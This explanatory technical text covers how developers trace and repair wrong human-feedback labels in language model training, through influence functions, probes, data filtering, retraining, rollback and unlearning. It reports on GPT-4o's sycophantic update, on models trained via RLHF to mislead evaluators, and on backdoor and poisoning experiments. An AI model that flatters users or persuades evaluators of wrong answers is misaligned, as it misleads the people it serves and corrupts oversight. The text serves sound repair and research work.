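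### Estimating a label's influence

If the records are missing, the developer can start by finding which stage of training introduced the fault. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this for Gemini by applying the usual SFT to a checkpoint that had only been through pretraining. They concluded that most of the model's safety-relevant traits came from those two stages, not from reinforcement learning. In the medical example, the developer could ask the SFT checkpoint about ibuprofen. If it gives the warning and the released model doesn't, a later stage introduced the fault.

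The next task is data attribution within that stage. Retraining without each example in turn would show its effect but would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions approximate that effect from a single trained model.

Let θ be the weights that minimise the average loss over *n* examples, and let ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> be the loss on example *i*. If the developer gives that example a little extra weight ε, the best weights move at the rate

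$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

The gradient ∇ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction in which the loss on example *i* rises fastest. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how strongly the data as a whole resist a move in each direction. Deleting the example amounts to setting ε to −1/*n*. Any quantity *f* that depends on the weights, such as the lead of the warfarin warning over the other answer, then changes by roughly

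$$\Delta f_{\text{delete}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

Flipping a label removes the old loss and adds the loss ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>′ for the opposite label, so

$$\Delta f_{\text{flip}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\big(\nabla \ell_i - \nabla \ell_i'\big)$$

For preference pairs, a simple relation connects the two. If the reward model gives probability *p* to the recorded verdict, the Bradley-Terry loss implies

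$$\Delta f_{\text{delete}} \approx (1-p)\,\Delta f_{\text{flip}}$$

Flipping a wrong label has twice the effect of deleting it when the reward model gives both verdicts equal probability, and about eight times the effect when the model has learned to give the wrong verdict a probability of 0.88. Ranking labels by the effect of deleting them can therefore place a well-learned error far down the list.

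These formulas assume that training reached a minimum, which is seldom true of large models, and that the change is small, which isn't true of deleting 3,000 labels. Influence functions also require access to the training data. Ai2 describes a study that used influence functions to find which kinds of writing support a given ability in Olmo 3. The study would not have been possible with most other language models, because their training data are not public.

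### Influence functions on human feedback

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to reward models. Here *f* is the loss on a small validation set of trusted preference pairs. A training pair is suspect if giving it more weight would raise that loss.

The Hessian is the main obstacle to calculating influence. In one study, the reward model was built on Llama-3-8B and had about 42 million trainable weights, so its Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. The researchers used an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took 92 seconds. An auditor could therefore reuse the compressed gradients to test a new suspicion with little extra computation.

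One test of influence functions used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with some labels flipped to favor longer answers (6.56% of the labels) or more sycophantic ones (4.17%). Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 by chance. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while other scoring methods reached about 0.6. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions also caught more of the flipped pairs than GPT-4o did, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

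With an AUC of 0.80, reviewers would still have to check many pairs by hand. If the scores of the length-biased and normal pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the 984 length-biased pairs would also flag about 36% of the normal ones. Reviewers would have to read nearly 5,900 pairs to find about 790 bad ones.

Reviewers of the original human labels found that 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs were mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. The random sample is small, but its 13% is close to the 14.9% that Song and colleagues got from a model judge. Another 38 of the suspicious pairs had correct labels and 15 were ties, so a developer that deleted all 100 without review would lose many good labels.

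The method also depends on knowing what kind of error to look for. Min and colleagues built one validation set of good, concise answers to find length bias and another of good, objective answers to find sycophancy. Fifty pairs were enough, but the AUC fell to 0.620 when the validation set came from a different dataset. To find the medical error, the developer would already have to suspect the medical labels and would need about 50 correctly labeled medical pairs.

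### Gradient similarity and activation probes

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian. The developer collects a few examples of the bad behaviour, computes the change to the weights that would make them more likely, and does the same for each training example. It then ranks the training examples by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\text{score}(z) = \cos\big(\nabla \ell_{\text{target}},\; \nabla \ell_z\big)$$

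A score near 1 means that training on example *z* pushes the weights in almost the same direction as training on the bad behaviour, and a score near 0 means the two directions are mostly unrelated.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, used this to search for 97 unsafe examples among about 41,800. (The paper gives the share of unsafe examples as below 0.025%, but its counts make it 0.23%.) Using the model's harmful answers as the target worked poorly because most words in a long harmful answer are ordinary, and their gradients outweigh those of the few harmful words. The researchers instead ran a safety classifier over the training data, checked its fewer than 200 candidates by hand, and used the confirmed unsafe examples as the target. Across the detection tests, this improved on the best earlier method by up to 7.5%. By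 the same logic, the medical developer should search with its 120 confirmed wrong labels instead of the released model's answers about ibuprofen.

An activation probe can score training examples for a behaviour without computing their gradients. A model writes some answers that clearly show the behaviour and others that clearly show its opposite. The developer feeds both kinds through a model and records the activations, the numbers its layers compute along the way. A simple classifier then finds the direction that best separates the two kinds, and each training example is scored by how far its activations lie in that direction. Goodfire has used a probe to choose 30,000 preference pairs to drop or flip. Probes take little compute, but the score measures whether an example resembles the behaviour, which doesn't prove that the example caused it.

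Goodfire's predictive data debugging can look for problems in preference data before training, even when no particular behaviour is suspected. It passes the preferred and rejected answers through a model and compares the concepts that each set activates. A public Goodfire tool displays these differences for clusters of similar pairs, and marks a result as doubtful if the direction of the difference changes between two halves of the dataset. The method's predictions match what models learn from DPO with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. It revealed that training on the Dolci dataset made a model flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, although tests of general sycophancy had shown almost no change.

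### When removing the top-ranked documents changes nothing

All these rankings are based on the assumption that removing the highest-ranked examples will weaken the behaviour. Rosser and Lee (2026) tested this on Olmo 3 in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* and mostly found no such effect.

They started with the 7-billion-parameter model from just before SFT. To limit the compute needed for repeated training, they used about 25,000 documents, 1% of the SFT data, and trained only a small set of added weights. They wrote 100 test questions for each of seven behaviours that changed during SFT: using bold type, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

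They ranked the documents with a language model judge, a probe, a comparison of activations before and after SFT, and EK-FAC, an efficient version of influence functions. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% of documents, retrained, and compared the result with removing a random 10%. They later repeated this with 25%. Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal reliably reduced. For the other six, removing the top 10% did no better than removing documents at random, and removing 25% did not help much. Removing the documents ranked highest by one probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

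Only about 50 of the documents (roughly 0.2%) contain wording like "your feelings are valid." Removing 2,500 documents ranked as the most likely causes of the phrase did not reduce how often the model produced it.

The ranking methods were not simply broken. In a control experiment, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to select 6,000 documents to remove.

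| Method | Bad documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge, which only read the documents, did best. EK-FAC's advantage over random choice was small enough to be due to chance. But the test was easy, because half the data was bad and it all came from one source.

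Two further experiments suggest why filtering failed on the real data. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, the same behaviours appeared, some more weakly, except that refusal did not increase. Refusal did increase when they added the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for it. They also deleted the markup for bold type from the training data, but the share of answers using bold did not fall.

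The researchers consider two explanations. SFT may teach the behaviours through faint signals spread over all the data, or the model may have learned them earlier as part of an assistant persona, a consistent character that almost any SFT data can bring out. They favor the second for Olmo 3 because its earlier training included chat and reasoning data. As this explanation predicts, filtering worked better when they started from a checkpoint that had not been trained on that data, but the improvement was modest.

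In a reply to the post, one reader compared the result with earlier work in which a hidden preference survived the removal of every example that seemed to carry it, and proposed that the cues for a persona are spread across the text in ways nobody can interpret. One of the researchers doubted this, and suspected that a real expert could find a slight slant in each document. Another reader tried to reproduce the bold-type experiment with Claude's help and found that, unlike in the original, removing bold from the right documents did reduce the model's use of it. The starting model in that attempt used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original. The reader warned that the replication could be subtly wrong, but the original bold-type result should count for little until someone resolves the discrepancy.

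The small scale of the training also limits the findings. The model trained at this scale gave a usable answer to only 49% of the test questions, compared with 98% for the released Olmo model, so some differences in behaviour may only reflect how well each model stays on task. The judge was also instructed to look for deference, hedging and uncritical compliance whatever the target was, which suits a target like both-sides framing better than one like bold type.

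However, a separate experiment by Google DeepMind supports the main finding. The team trained a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers from a stronger Gemini model, and it learned to doubt that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with ones from other models removed the doubt. The team argues that attribution methods suit behaviours that depend on a few examples, but fail when any large enough part of the data will produce the behaviour, because the examples left after a removal are enough to teach it.

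### What this means for wrong labels

The six behaviours that resisted filtering are common chatbot habits, and none of them came from wrong labels. A misread guideline produces something more specific, so refusal, which Rosser and Lee could filter, is probably a closer comparison. Goodfire's most successful repair also concerned refusals, while its changes only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics. Leaving out advice to see a doctor could be either kind of behaviour, because the wrong labels reward it directly and pretraining text also contributes to it.

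The developer should therefore treat a ranking as a list of labels to check. A label can be wrong even if removing it changes nothing, and a correct label can rank high because it resembles the fault. To test whether the identified labels are enough to explain the fault, the developer has to change them, retrain at small scale and ask the new model about ibuprofen.

Ranking saves the most work when errors are rare and scattered. In the medical example, the random check found that about 60% of the labels are wrong, so even a perfect ranking would spare reviewers less than half of the remaining 4,800 pairs. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per human preference, judging all of them again would cost about $5,000.

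## Retraining from before the error

The most direct way to repair a model is to go back to a checkpoint saved before training used the wrong labels and repeat the training that followed. How much training must be repeated depends on when the labels were first used, and hardly at all on how many of them are wrong.

### Where to restart and what to repeat

The developer should restart from the last checkpoint saved before any wrong label affected the weights. In the medical example, the lineage traced above shows that this is the SFT checkpoint. The developer deletes or corrects the 3,000 labels, trains a new reward model, and repeats reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint. The developer has no use for the old policy's answers, because the new policy generates its own.

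To restart partway through a run, the developer needs a checkpoint containing the weights, the position in the data and the running averages of past gradients that common training algorithms keep. For a model with 7 billion weights, each checkpoint takes up about 100 gigabytes. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, quote a cloud storage price of $0.026 per gigabyte per month, or about $2.60 a month per checkpoint. Storing many checkpoints is cheap compared with repeating even a short stretch of training.

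In this invented example, supervised fine-tuning cost $200,000, the reward model $50,000 and reinforcement learning $750,000. Reinforcement learning took 1,000 steps, used both the reward model and a verifier, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

| Source of the error | Restart from | Repeat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Base model | All three stages | $1,000,000 |
| Preference pairs | SFT checkpoint | Reward model and reinforcement learning | $800,000 |
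| Verifier, faulty from the start | SFT checkpoint | Reinforcement learning | $750,000 |
| Verifier, faulty from step 850 | Step 800 | The last 200 steps | $150,000 |

Repairing the medical labels this way would cost $800,000, with only $50,000 of that going to the stage that used them. Removing a single wrong pair would cost the same, which is one reason developers leave isolated errors alone.

The figure for demonstrations is probably too low, because annotators compared answers written by the old SFT model, and a new one may write answers that those comparisons don't cover well. Replacing all 100,000 pairs would add at least $100,000 at Lambert's price of a dollar or more per pair.

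Discovering the error late adds to the cost. In the medical example, the developer also used the faulty reward model to choose SFT data for its next model. If that model has since gone through the same three stages, repairing it costs another $1,000,000.

OpenAI ran into this timing problem with a mostly harmless fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score answers with those words higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit spread to answers outside that personality, and the SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples of it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to the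 prompt for Codex, its coding agent, to reduce the mentions. That was a sensible response to this habit, but a developer that discovered a dangerous fault at the same point would have a much harder choice.

### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way of training that makes later removals cheaper. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, and it works as follows:

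1. Divide the data at random into *S* shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing any information between the models.
3. Divide each shard into *R* slices. Train on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice.
4. To make a prediction, run all *S* models and take a majority vote or an average.
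5. To remove an example, find its shard, go back to the checkpoint saved before its slice came in, and retrain that one model from there.

Removing one example means retraining one model out of *S*. Because the later slices still have to go back in, slicing saves less than one might expect. On average, the developer repeats this share of the shard's training:

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

Slicing can therefore speed up an average removal by at most 1.5 times, however many slices there are. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing one example takes about 3.4% as much training as the original run.

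The savings shrink when there are several examples to remove. With the same 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues' method was 4.63 times faster than full retraining at removing 8 examples from a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster at removing 18 from a dataset of photographed house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images with the right answer among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too few pictures of each of the 1,000 classes. The loss was much smaller, about 4 points in top-guess accuracy with 10 shards, when every model started from one already trained on other images. This is closer to the situation of a language model developer, who also starts from a pretrained model.

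If the developer removes *K* randomly scattered examples at once from a dataset of *N*, the expected number of examples it has to retrain on is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right) - K$$

The term (1 − 1/*S*)<sup>*K*</sup> is the chance that a given shard contains none of the *K* examples. With 20 shards, 8 scattered examples affect 34% of the shards on average, 20 affect 64%, and 60 affect 95%. In the experiments, too, the saving from sharding disappeared at about three removals per shard. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists the retraining needed for simultaneous removals from several shards as one of SISA's limitations.

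With 3,000 wrong medical labels, each shard would contain about 150, and the chance that a given shard contains none is 0.95<sup>3000</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>67</sup>. So the developer would have to retrain on all 97,000 remaining pairs. Slicing wouldn't help, because the first slice would contain a wrong label in about 95% of the shards.

Grouping examples into shards by the source of their labels restores the saving in retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues propose a similar method for privacy requests, in which the examples people are likely to withdraw go into a few small shards. They tested this on an imagined company whose customers in three countries ask for deletion at different rates. Retraining involved fewer examples, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards.

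The developer could group oversight labels by subject, annotation team or guideline version. Grouped by subject, the 5,000 medical pairs would fill one of 20 shards, so repairing the reward model would cost at most $2,500 instead of $50,000. But the developer has to choose the grouping before it knows what will go wrong. Sharding by subject would not help if an annotation team made the same mistake in every subject. It also leaves only one model trained on medical comparisons, and the other 19 would outvote it on medical questions unless the developer sent those questions to that model alone.

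Even the right grouping saves little in this example, because the policy learned from all 20 reward models in a single run. The developer still has to repeat $750,000 of reinforcement learning, so the total cost falls only from $800,000 to $752,500. Sharding the policy too would require running 20 language models for every answer. SISA therefore suits a reward model or classifier that a developer uses directly, but helps much less with a policy trained against one.

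### Rollback

Rollback means putting an earlier model back into service without any retraining. It can take a day, and it removes the influence of every label used after that model was trained, including wrong ones that nobody has identified, but it also removes the benefits of the later training.

OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on April 29, attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone,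 had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A thumbs-up can accurately record that a user liked an answer and still be wrong as an oversight label if it rewards flattery, because OpenAI's own standard for its models discourages sycophancy. The error is systematic and a policy can exploit it, but OpenAI had no list of mistaken ratings to delete.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of behaviour showed few problems, but it had no deployment test for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, so this one shared the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it based on the user trial, a decision it later called wrong.

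OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. It began the rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users also lost the update's intended improvements, which involved memory and more recent data.

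OpenAI could move this quickly because it didn't need to know which change was at fault. It also had a recent version to return to, having released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. That version may have had the problem too. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, and announced further training changes to steer them away from sycophancy.

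The developer in the medical example may have no such earlier version. If the faulty policy was its first release, the only clean model is the SFT checkpoint, which has had no preference training. Rolling back also doesn't fix the smaller model trained on the released policy's demonstrations. If a good earlier version does exist, the developer can serve it while looking for the remaining errors and preparing a proper rerun.

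### A rerun with the training signal repaired

Developers rarely publish the results of repeating a training run with a faulty signal corrected. One of the few direct comparisons exists because other researchers tried to build on a well-known result.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. In one experiment, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. During training, a reward model trained on general human preferences scored its responses. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. After the training, they approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, although accuracy had barely changed. The share of wrong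 answers they approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of standard training practice.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported serious faults in the original paper's code. The reward model had scored the arguments without seeing the stories, and the policy had seen only the first 480 or so tokens of each story. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could usually only guess and argue persuasively, and the reward model had no way to tell a true argument from a false but plausible one. When the researchers repeated the original training, the policy ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

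They then gave both models the full stories. This required a newer base model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and they also had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had started at about 52% and ended at about 50%. (An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%, but the conclusion is the same.)

Part of this difference could come from the newer model or the change in prompting. A second run kept both changes but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so giving both models the text accounts for most of the gain of roughly 20 points. However, accuracy did not fall in this run as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the decline in the original experiment. Chandna and colleagues could not investigate further on their budget,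 since each run with full stories occupied eight A100 data-centre chips for about three days.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. This defence is partly convincing for the reward model, since nobody reads 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. It is weaker for the policy, which had to answer questions about text it had never received. They also didn't mention these limits in their paper.

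The rerun covered only one of the original study's three settings and included no human evaluators, so it doesn't show that people would judge the repaired model's answers more accurately. Its write-up also doesn't dispute that optimising for human approval can teach models to mislead. The rerun does show how much a repaired signal can add. Removing the effect of the bad rewards from the first model would at best have left it guessing honestly, because it had never had the chance to learn the task. The gain came from new training on rewards that depended on the right answer.

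### Retraining as the standard for other repairs

Many researchers treat a retrained model as the standard for judging every other repair, because a model that never trained on the wrong labels can't contain their influence. Any difference between it and an edited model therefore means the edit either missed something or did damage. Bourtoule and colleagues add that retraining is easy to understand and needs no theory of how a label affects the weights.

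Comparing an edited model with one retrained from before the error is expensive. A developer that has spent $800,000 on the retrained model could release it and would no longer need the edit. Hardly anyone therefore makes this comparison when repairing a large model. Researchers can make it on small models and hope that a method that comes close to retraining there will do so at full scale.

Chance variation between runs makes the comparison more expensive still, because edited models must be compared with a distribution of retrained models rather than a single one. As an invented example, suppose retrained models give the warfarin warning 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs. An edited model that gives it 85% of the time might look like a failure next to a retrained model at 93% and a success next to one at 84%. If edited models vary just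 as much, detecting an average difference of 2 points would take about 32 models of each kind, and the retrained ones alone would cost $25.6 million. The variation can also be far larger. Five of the ten runs described earlier collapsed, although the runs differed only in their seed.

Retraining also repeats any errors left in the data, as Goel and colleagues found with image classifiers. Spending $800,000 on a rerun with only 120 of the medical errors known would make no sense when having people judge all 5,000 medical pairs again costs about $5,000. If the developer can't wait for the new judgments, it can drop every label made under the faulty guideline. This discards 2,000 correct labels, but it removes the undiscovered errors along with the known ones.

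The standard may also be stricter than a developer with wrong labels needs, since it comes from privacy law. Bourtoule and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of an attacker who plants bad training data, where the aim is only to undo the damage to the model's performance. A developer correcting accidental errors has much the same aim.

Retraining is still the best evidence of what the wrong labels caused, and a small version of the experiment is often practical. The developer could train a few small models with the wrong labels and a few with the corrected ones, identify the differences in behaviour between the two groups that exceed the variation between seeds, and then test the repaired full-size model for each one.

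## Editing a trained model to remove wrong labels

Repeating the affected training in the medical example would cost $800,000. The alternative, machine unlearning, changes the released model's weights directly and makes sense only if it costs much less. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) allowed each method they tested at most a tenth of the original training compute.

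Researchers developed most of these methods to delete personal data and tested them mainly on image classifiers. Much of the evidence therefore comes from labeled pictures, and some of it probably doesn't apply to judgements of answers.

### Gradient ascent on the wrong labels

Ordinary training lowers the loss on an example by moving the weights against the gradient of that loss. Gradient ascent reverses the sign for the wrong examples. If θ stands for the weights, *S* for the wrong labels found so far and η for the step size, each step is

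$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i$$

Developers often alternate these steps with ordinary training on the remaining data, to protect what the model should keep.

Gradient ascent on a wrong preference pair first shrinks the reward lead of the answer marked as better, then reverses it. As the lead falls from 2 to −2, the size of the loss gradient with respect to each reward rises from 0.12 to 0.88, and the loss has no maximum at which the edit would stop. Training on the reversed label moves the rewards in the same direction, but its gradient shrinks from 0.88 to 0.12 over the same range, so the updates shrink on their own.

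The missing stopping point causes trouble in practice. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) used ascent to remove pictures from image classifiers and compared 100 edited models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either left the model almost unchanged or wrecked it. When only ten random pictures were removed, some runs seemed to succeed, but only with the right step size and stopping point. Without retrained models to compare against, a developer wouldn't know which runs those were. For one set of pictures, alternating ascent with ordinary training worked without breaking the model, but removing 0.2% of the data this way took about a quarter as much computation as retraining.

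They also argue that ascent often aims at the wrong target. A model retrained without some randomly chosen pictures should do about as well on them as on new pictures. If its accuracies on the removed set and on new data are Acc<sub>*S*</sub> and Acc<sub>new</sub>, then

$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{Acc}_S| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2|S|\varepsilon^2}$$

For 3,000 removed examples, the chance of a gap of 3 percentage points or more is below 1%. A method that makes the model fail on those examples therefore makes it less like the retrained model. The argument is weaker for wrong labels, because a retrained model should disagree with many of them.

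Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analysed a simple linear classifier in which the removed examples share a feature with examples that stay. Retraining keeps most of the weight on that feature because the remaining examples support it, while gradient ascent on the removed examples reduces it. For some sizes of the removed set, every ascent step moves the model further from the retrained one, so leaving it unedited would be better.

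However, if a developer has found only 120 of 3,000 wrong labels, differing from the retrained model isn't necessarily a fault. The retrained model would still mark down medical referrals, so overshooting it might bring the policy closer to the right behaviour. The risk is that ascent also trains the policy away from everything else the 120 preferred answers have in common, such as fluency or directness.

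### Removing an effect in one calculated step

The influence formula used for tracing labels can also produce an edit. The developer computes the gradient of each wrong label at the final weights, adds the gradients up, and multiplies the sum by the inverse of the Hessian:

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i$$

The formula sets the size of the edit, so the developer doesn't have to decide when to stop. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues explicitly exempt influence-based methods from their criticism of ascent, because these methods aren't designed to make the model fail on the removed examples. But the formula assumes, among other things, that the change is small, so the edit is unreliable for removing 3,000 labels at once.

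Another approach is to save the change that each batch made to the weights during training, and later subtract the changes from batches that contained wrong labels. This is inexact because it ignores how later training altered the effect of those changes. For example, if a model has a single weight that moves 1% of the way towards each new label, only 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 13%, of an early change remains after 200 more steps. Subtracting the whole change would remove about 7.5 times as much as remains.

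The method also needs a lot of storage. The 100,000 preference pairs make 1,563 batches of 64, and saving the weight changes from every batch would take about 22 terabytes for a reward model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per weight. Even with those changes saved, around 86% of the batches contain a wrong medical label, so subtracting the changes from all of those batches would undo most of the training. The method works much better for a few bad batches near the end of a run than for errors scattered throughout.

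Certified removal adds a guarantee to an influence-style update. The developer trains with added noise, which hides small differences between models. After each removal, the developer calculates an upper limit on how far the edited model could be from a retrained one, and retrains if that limit exceeds what the noise can hide. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains how an attacker can exploit the retraining rule. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, in *Hard to Forget*, designed training data that cause large approximation errors on removal, which triggers retraining more often and cancels the computation saved by editing.

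Accidental errors could have the same effect. A label that barely changed the model is easy to certify as removed, but removing thousands that taught it a rule would probably exceed the limit immediately. The guarantees also mostly require a convex loss, which has no separate local minima, and large neural networks don't have one. A reward model would meet this requirement if the developer froze everything except its last layer, because training on preference pairs would then be ordinary logistic regression. It would no longer meet it if the labels had also changed the earlier layers.

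### Dampening selected weights

Selective synaptic dampening involves no further training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the known wrong examples and to the data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter unusually much to the wrong ones. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, give the rule. Let *F*<sub>*S*,*i*</sub> be the importance of weight *i* for the known wrong examples and *F*<sub>*D*,*i*</sub> its importance for all the training data. Then

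$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta_i \cdot \min\!\left(\lambda\,\dfrac{F_{D,i}}{F_{S,i}},\, 1\right) & \text{if } F_{S,i} > \alpha\, F_{D,i} \\[2mm] \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The developer chooses α, the threshold for changing a weight, and λ, which controls how much the weight shrinks. With α at 10 and λ at 1, a weight that matters 50 times as much to the wrong examples shrinks to a fiftieth of its value, while one that matters 5 times as much doesn't change.

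The method assumes that a network stores memorized exceptions in a few specialised weights. That assumption fits an isolated misclick better than the medical labels.

### Unlearning first in the reward model, then in the policy

None of these methods can remove a preference pair directly from a policy trained against a reward model. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed editing the reward model and then using it to adjust the policy. Their method has four steps:

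1. The policy answers 500 prompts. A separate, public reward model scores the answers, and those below a threshold count as unsatisfactory. People set the threshold after judging 50 of the answers. Between 24% and 29% of the answers fell below it.
2. For each unsatisfactory answer, an algorithm looks for training pairs that explain its high reward. It describes each pair by the difference between the reward model's internal features for the two answers. It then adds the nearest pairs one at a time until some weighted average of them matches the features of the unsatisfactory answer, or comes as close as the data allow. This selects about 2% of the pairs.
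3. Gradient ascent on the selected pairs produces an edited reward model.
4. Reinforcement learning continues from the existing policy. The edited reward model scores answers only to the prompts that had gone badly, while a penalty keeps the policy close to its old answers on the rest.

With *r*′ for the edited reward and π<sub>0</sub> for the old policy, the last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad prompts}}\,[\,r'(a)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good prompts}}\,[\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\,]$$

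Liu and colleagues tested this on dialogue and summarisation, using models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights and two reinforcement learning algorithms. GPT-4 chose the policies' answers over the SFT model's 67–71% of the time before the edit and 73–80% afterwards. The last step used about 3% as many examples as the original reinforcement learning. If cost fell in proportion, the medical developer would pay about $22,500 for it instead of $750,000.

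The penalty in the last step was essential. Without it, GPT-4 rated the edited policy's answers better than the original policy's 84–92% of the time on the prompts that had gone badly, but only 32–46% of the time on all 500 prompts. The policy had improved on about a quarter of the prompts by getting worse on the others. With the penalty, GPT-4 rated the edited policy's answers better in 69–75% of comparisons overall.

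These results show that the procedure improves a policy, but not that it removes the influence of wrong labels. Liu and colleagues compared the edited policy with the original, not with a policy retrained on better data, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. The public reward model that identified the unsatisfactory answers was also one of the two judges, although the other, GPT-4, mostly agreed with it.

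The selected pairs weren't necessarily wrong. In one, a user had asked for comfortable casual trousers and the preferred answer suggested leggings. The label was reasonable, but it had contributed to a bad answer about what to wear to a job interview. A developer with a list of wrong labels could skip the search and apply ascent to those labels, to avoid unlearning good ones. The developer would still need a set of medical prompts to train the policy on.

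### When the developer knows only some of the errors

In 2024, Goel and colleagues studied the problem facing the medical developer that has found 120 of its 3,000 errors. They gave each unlearning method a random share of the corrupted examples, from 10% to 100%, and measured accuracy separately on the affected kind of picture and on everything else.

They tested two kinds of corruption. To create a backdoor, they put a small patch of white pixels on 1% of the training pictures and gave all those pictures the same label. The trained model then gave that label to any picture with the patch. The other was the label swap described earlier, between cats and dogs in one dataset and maples and oaks in another.

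| Method | Backdoor | Confused labels | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the known errors | No gain until about 80% are known | Steady gain as more are known | 50 minutes |
| Further training on the remaining data | Poor | Better than SCRUB | 11 minutes |
| SCRUB (ascent on known errors, alternating with steps that preserve other answers) | Poor, but better than further training | Worse than further training | 17 minutes |
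| Imitating a randomly initialised model on known errors | Poor | Poor | 33 minutes |
| Selective dampening | Works with 10% known | No gain | 2 minutes |

The failure of retraining described earlier thus comes from the backdoor test. A model can learn to associate a distinctive patch with a label from only a few pictures, so the patched pictures left in the data taught it the association again. Confused labels are more like the errors a misread guideline would produce, and with them retraining did better with each additional error found.

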